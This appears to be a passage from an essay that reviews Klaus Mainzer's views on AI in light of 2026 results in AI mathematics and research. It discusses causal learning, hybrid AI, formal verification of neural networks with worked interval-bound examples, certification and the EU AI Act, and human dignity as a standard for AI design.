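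They have also gone far beyond simple mathematics. In 2023, Mainzer thought that a chatbot could not recognise a prime number. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected density, followed in November 2026.

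The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described another case in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. If the table has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is quick to compute even for large tables. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions that the proof assistant Lean can check. The training data could not have contained a proof, because nobody had found one before.

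Programming has gone the same way, though less completely. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. They still fail at much practical programming, but a system that only imitated old programs could hardly finish nearly half of such varied tasks by itself.

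The main changes are in how developers train these systems and what tools they let them use. Mainzer describes reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, as comparing the chatbot's texts with sample texts and improving them step by step. For mathematics and programming, however, developers now let a model attempt the same problem many times. A second program checks the answers or runs the code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A solution can earn the reward without resembling any text the model has seen. When in use, the model can also run a program it has written, read the error message and try something else.

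The underlying network still learns statistically and probably produces many of its ideas by recognising patterns. But the system as a whole now generates guesses and tests them, which is closer to the procedure Mainzer credits to Kant than to the habits he finds in Hume.

*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, reports a different weakness. They built 544 questions that are easy for people from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

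The best models of 2026 can produce research mathematics and still misread a picture. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from Mainzer and Kahle, who treat perception as the strength of learning from data and assign logic to symbolic AI. Ute Schmid, a computer scientist from Bamberg who spoke alongside Mainzer in March 2025, was closer to the truth when she said, as acatech reports, that loading a dishwasher could still drive a robot to despair.

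### Causes still take experiments

The mathematical results do not bear on the kidney stone example, because a proof follows from axioms and can be found without intervening in the world. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still could not tell which treatment to give from the table's numbers without their labels, and neither could a human reasoner such as Kant.

A better test of causal learning is whether AI can choose good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended tasks from AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran them all so that programming skill would not affect the result. For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently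 as these best attempts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These results are hard to square with the claim that causal thinking is foreign to such systems. But in a way they support Mainzer's more general thesis, because the model made progress by doing experiments. AI research is also unusually convenient for experiments. A researcher can change one setting of a program, leave everything else alone, and repeat the run as often as the budget allows. A cancer drug trial needs patients who agree to take part, and it can take years to see who survives. An AI might design a better trial than a doctor would, but it would still have to recruit patients and wait for the results.

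### Dreyfus's mistake and the case for hybrid AI

In the foreword to the 2022 book, Mainzer and Kahle warn against declaring fixed limits to AI too readily, a mistake Mainzer then made with ChatGPT. They recall the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus rightly saw that rules alone do not produce intuitive skill. A pupil can learn the first few driving lessons from a textbook but then has to practise, and nobody perfects a golf stroke by following rules. But these were limits of symbolic AI, and neural networks later overcame many of them. Mainzer and Kahle conclude that limits can only apply to particular systems, fields and stages of development.

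They write that the background knowledge mathematicians use to find solutions makes them doubt whether AI could ever do it, but they wisely add that one cannot rule it out in principle. The results of 2026 have shown that AI can find solutions to hard problems, so they were wrong if that was their doubt. Whether AI can find solutions in the way that people do remains open, partly because nobody can say in much detail how people do it.

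They propose hybrid AI, which includes combining learning algorithms with logic and explicit knowledge. A small example in the book, written in the programming language Prolog, shows what logic contributes. The program is told that there are direct flights from Lisbon to Frankfurt and from Frankfurt to Stuttgart. It also has a rule that a city can be reached if there is a direct flight to a place from which it can be reached. It can then deduce that one can get from Lisbon to Stuttgart, without being given an example of that journey. On larger tasks, computing every possible connection can take unacceptably long, and the grammar of a natural language is too complicated for anyone to write down in such rules. Learning from examples can help where nobody knows the rules.

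Others in Germany hold similar views. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Hybride KI* points out that several celebrated AI applications already combine machine learning with formally represented human knowledge, and argues that larger models alone will not solve the fundamental problems. Andreas Hotho, a computer scientist, told the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computing society, that strong language models can now move between rules and uncertainty, which makes rule-based methods easier to apply again. Such methods can also help with the errors language models keep making.

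AI proofs in Lean fit this idea quite well. A network trained on data proposes the steps, and a program that follows strict logical rules accepts or rejects them. Mainzer deserves some credit for recommending this combination, though he underestimated how much the trained network could do. He expected people to supply much of the formal knowledge, but these systems can write the formal proofs themselves. They have done so without the neuromorphic and quantum computers that the book also discusses under hybrid AI.

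Mainzer and Kahle did not take a position on how far hybrid AI would go. Their last chapter, on its prospects, gives about two pages to an optimistic vision and then about six to a sceptical view. So far, the optimistic vision has been more accurate about proofs and programs.

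## Verified software, certification and human responsibility

Mainzer wants to combine learning with logic mainly for safety. He made the argument most fully in a talk in Munich in May 2019, published in Rust and Mainzer's *Die Zukunft der Medizin* (2020). A neural network can have a million units and a billion connections. Statistical physics lets us predict how such a system behaves as a whole, for instance whether its training will converge, but the network is a black box because it has too many parameters for us to identify the local cause of any one output. If we cannot separate causes from effects, Mainzer says, we cannot determine who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. He therefore wants researchers to study machine learning more thoroughly before anyone turns to ethics and law.

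In his 2025 chapter, Mainzer argues that testing reveals only the faults that testers happen to trigger. To rule out faults altogether, engineers would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a stated requirement for every permitted input. He concludes that developers of safety-critical systems should combine machine learning with causal learning and proof assistants, which check each step of such a proof.

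### Finding the cause of an accident

The computer scientist Christian Becker-Asano described the black box problem in AI to the Humboldt Foundation (2022). If a car drives past a stop sign because its AI has misclassified the sign, engineers can take a snapshot of the network at that moment, but they find only a mass of data. A sticker on the sign can be enough to cause such an error.

However, engineers can find the cause of a failure without understanding the data. They can run the same network on the same image without the sticker. If the network now recognises the sign, the sticker caused the failure. Mainzer recommends this kind of experiment for causal learning. It is much easier with a network than with a human driver, because nobody can put a driver back into the same state. But the experiment explains only this one failure, and engineers still do not know which other images the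 network would misread. Daniel Rückert, another researcher, told the foundation that after more training, something that worked before may no longer work.

Courts can also assign responsibility without knowing what happened inside the network. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. When technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, it lets courts presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely. Mainzer is right that engineers need to know what caused an accident to prevent the next one, but he goes too far when he makes this knowledge a condition of all legal responsibility.

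### Why tests are not enough

One of Mainzer's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed in the wrong kind of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. Testers who typed slowly would never have seen it, but with practice operators became fast enough to trigger it.

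Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes a huge number of tests. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, whom Mainzer cites, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of their driving m miles without a death would be about e^(−1.09m/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. The cars would have to cover that distance without a single death before we could be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years, and strictly speaking the count would start again after every change to the software.

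The second edition of Mainzer's AI book also has a section on how safe human institutions are. The comparison is fair because people, like neural networks, are black boxes. We license drivers after some lessons and a test, without examining their brains. But people are similar enough that we know roughly what to expect from a new driver from long experience with others, whereas a neural network can fail in ways that no driver would.

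Mainzer accepts less than full proof for some software. His lecture slides *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning* rank methods by accuracy, with ad hoc testing lowest. In model-based testing, a tool generates inputs from a formal model of the design and compares each output with what the model allows. Theorem proving is the most accurate, but Mainzer concedes that proof assistants have few practical uses so far and cannot keep up with the growing complexity of industrial software. He mentions a Paris metro line as a success for Coq (now Rocq), his favourite proof assistant. The famous case in Paris is the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, and its engineers proved the safety-critical software correct with a different formal method, called B. Mainzer credits the wrong tool, but the example still shows that formal proof can work for a real railway.

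### Proofs that cover every input

These ideas go back to the constructive mathematics of Mainzer's doctoral thesis. *Proof and Computation* (2018), which he edited with Peter Schuster and Helmut Schwichtenberg, connects proofs with programs. For example, software can extract a sorting program from a constructive proof that every list of numbers has a sorted version. The program is correct for every list because the proof covers every list. In *From Mathesis Universalis to Provability, Computability, and Constructivity* (2019), Mainzer connects such work with Leibniz's hope for a universal formal language in which machines could verify theorems. With a neural network, by contrast, training produces the weights first, and somebody then has to look for a proof about them.

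For a machine that runs indefinitely, the proof often relies on an invariant, a relation that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Mainzer's example is a network switch with four inputs and four outputs. Two researchers in Marseille verified part of it in Coq. They described that part both as a circuit and by the behaviour they wanted. Then they proved that the two descriptions start in matching states, that every permitted input leads from matching states to matching states, and that matching states give the same output. The circuit therefore behaves correctly however long it runs.

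Mainzer argues that we could in principle verify neural networks in the same way, because a digital network is equivalent to an automaton. That is true, but the automaton can be enormous. A network of only 300 units that are either on or off has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states.

Verifiers therefore calculate bounds instead of going through the states. As Ladner (2023) explains in *Neural Network Verification*, single test inputs can miss outliers, so one passes whole intervals of inputs through the network at once. As an illustration, which is not Mainzer's own, take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

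y = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b).

The function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a common building block of neural networks. We can bound the terms one at a time:

1. a + b lies between 0 and 2, and so does max(0, a + b).
2. a − b lies between −1 and 1, so max(0, a − b) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

This proof covers infinitely many inputs. A million tests with results between 0 and 2 would not, on their own, rule out a result of 50 for some untried input.

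The proof is sound but loose. If a is at least b, then y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. Otherwise y = a + b. The true range is therefore 0 to 2. For y to be −1, the first term would have to be 0 and the second 1, but the first term is 0 only when a and b are both 0, which makes the second 0 too. The proof allows −1 because it bounds the terms separately, ignoring that they depend on the same inputs. It is good enough if safety requires only that y never falls below −2. It cannot show that y is never negative, even though the network meets that requirement.

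The looseness tends to grow with the number of layers. Suppose a layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer does the same with the results, producing 2a and 2b. The true ranges are now twice as wide as those of a and b, but the interval bounds are four times as wide because they double at each layer. After 20 such layers, the true ranges have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the bounds by 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the bounds are about a thousand times too wide. Real layers combine hundreds or thousands of numbers, so interval bounds ignore many more dependencies. Ladner reduces the problem by replacing intervals with zonotopes, geometric shapes that can represent how quantities depend on one another.

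We found the exact range above by treating two cases separately. Each max(0, x) whose x can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so n of them can give up to 2ⁿ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a method that avoids many of these cases, and used it to prove properties of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 max(0, x) units. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly for every network would also give us fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

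By 2025 the leading verifiers could handle some image networks with millions of parameters. They usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of one given picture will not change the network's answer, which is much weaker than proving that the network recognises stop signs. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and in late 2026 no one was close to proving how one of them behaves in general.

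The size of a system is a bigger obstacle to verifying it than undecidability is. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker can decide for every program whether it will behave as required. But a neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, and if it consists of weighted sums and max(0, x), a computer can in principle determine exactly whether its outputs stay within given bounds. The limit does apply to AI agents that write and run programs of any kind. Engineers can still require those programs to come with a checkable proof, though this also rules out some safe programs.

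### Choosing the requirement

Mainzer calls a program "certified" if somebody can verify that it follows a given specification. A certified program can therefore still be dangerous if the specification is wrong, and two of the disasters he cites illustrate this problem. The Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996 reused software from Ariane 4. A number related to horizontal speed always fitted into 16 bits on Ariane 4's flight path, but not on Ariane 5's. A proof based on Ariane 4's flights would have been valid but would not have covered the new path. On the Boeing 737 Max, a program repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high, and two crashes killed 346 people. The program worked largely as its designers had specified, so proving that it met its specification would have certified software that made the aircraft dangerous.

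Engineers can write down part of what "drives safely" means. Suppose two cars are travelling at speed v, one behind the other, and the front car brakes at rate c. The rear car reacts after time t and brakes at rate b, which is no greater than c. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2c).

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, the gap must be about 34 metres if the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the front car at 8. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's rate to 4, the gap must be 71 metres. Somebody has to decide which braking rates the car should assume. The formula also assumes that the car has detected the one in front. Engineers train neural networks for detection because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a car or a cyclist.

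The requirement "is honest" is even harder to formalize. Checking whether a system's statements are true is not enough, because an honest speaker can be mistaken and a liar can tell the truth by accident. A formal requirement would have to refer to what the system itself takes to be true, and somebody would have to find that in its internal activity. Researchers can interpret some of this activity, which makes Mainzer's black box somewhat less opaque, but they cannot interpret enough of it for the kind of proof he wants.

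Checking what an AI produces is often easier than verifying the AI itself. When Lean accepts a proof, it does not matter how the network found it. Engineers can similarly let a small, verified program brake the car whenever the gap falls below the limit. The Therac-20 had independent hardware that blocked dangerous doses even if the software failed. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25, which had some of the same software faults. Mainzer's plan to control machine learning with proof assistants is most realistic as a check on outputs. Such a check still requires something that a program can measure, and there is no formula for a correct diagnosis as there is for a braking distance.

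### Certificates in Germany and the EU

In a 2020 essay, Mainzer wrote that AI tools, like all technical tools, need certificates if people are to trust them, and that he was working on certification standards in a steering group on behalf of the federal government. Wolfgang Wahlster led the group, according to the acknowledgements in Mainzer and Kahle's book. Wahlster had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as science fiction.

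The German standards organisations DIN and DKE published the group's roadmap in November 2020 and a second edition in December 2022. In the first edition, the experts recommended an initial check of how critical an AI system is, so that a program that suggests films does not have to pass the same tests as a medical device. They also proposed a national programme called "Trusted AI" to develop reliable test methods as a basis for certificates. The second edition again included a certification programme among its main recommendations. Certification based on tests is more modest than Mainzer's ideal of software as safe as a mathematical proof, but it suits systems that nobody can prove correct.

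The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider has to show, among other things, that it has managed the risks, documented the system and made human oversight possible. In many cases providers assess themselves, while independent bodies assess products such as higher-risk medical devices. The Act requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance, but not formal proof.

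Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply in late 2026. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Conformity assessment was originally due to become mandatory in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these deadlines, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed to move them to December 2027 and August 2028. In late 2026, therefore, assessment was not yet mandatory for medical devices under either timetable, and probably not for recruitment. Self-driving cars mostly fall under separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

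Systems that keep learning are also difficult to certify. According to Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1 safety*, current approaches to safety assume that a certified system will never change, so any further learning invalidates the certificate. This does not affect aircraft autopilots, which do not learn. Manufacturers of other systems can freeze the weights before approval, but then they may need a new approval for every update, even one that repairs a dangerous fault.

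### AI as a service

A system can meet every requirement and still be one that people should not build. Mainzer's *Technikgestaltung* (shaping technology) addresses this problem. In traditional technology assessment, as he describes it, developers tinker freely and experts judge the results afterwards, which may be too late. He admits that nobody can plan innovation, but thinks governments can set incentives for the results they want. Ethics would then encourage good inventions instead of slowing innovation down. He compares this to the social market economy, in which the state sets a framework for competition. His standard is the dignity of the individual, which he calls the supreme axiom of parliamentary democracy. In the 2025 chapter, he adds autonomy to this standard.

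Mainzer believes that Europe must assert these values in a worldwide contest. In the talk published in Rust and Mainzer, he said that Silicon Valley companies ultimately want a successful business model, while China puts collective harmony and state security first. His main evidence is China's social scoring, which he describes as a project to collect complete data on all citizens and rate them centrally. This description was exaggerated, though common in 2019. China has blacklists of people who ignore court judgments, various local schemes and extensive records on companies, but no single score for every citizen. The EU's AI Act has since adopted part of Mainzer's position by banning social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

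Europe can hardly insist on its values if it depends on others for its technology. Mainzer (2022), in *Renewable Energy and Sustainable Digitalisation*, notes that Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021, and recommends a varied portfolio of technologies in both energy and computing. The advice is sensible, but he describes a contest between whole systems and so obscures the disagreements within each. For example, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, while several European governments later fought for exceptions when the EU wanted to restrict it.

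People also disagree about what counts as a service. Mainzer's example is Munich's large hospitals, which he says nobody could now run without computers and AI to coordinate patients, staff and equipment. Suppose such a program recommends when to discharge people. One patient wants to stay another night, another needs the bed, the nurses are overworked, and the hospital loses money on long stays. The program serves somebody whatever it recommends, so Mainzer's standard does not settle whose interests should come first.

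Dignity rules out some ways of choosing between people. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that in an unavoidable accident a car must not select its victims by personal features such as age or sex. By the same reasoning, a hospital program must not rank patients by their usefulness to society. But dignity does not settle which of two equally ill patients should get the last bed, nor does autonomy if both want it. Mainzer calls for stronger human judgement alongside certified algorithms, but does not say whether the doctor, the hospital or parliament should make the final decision.
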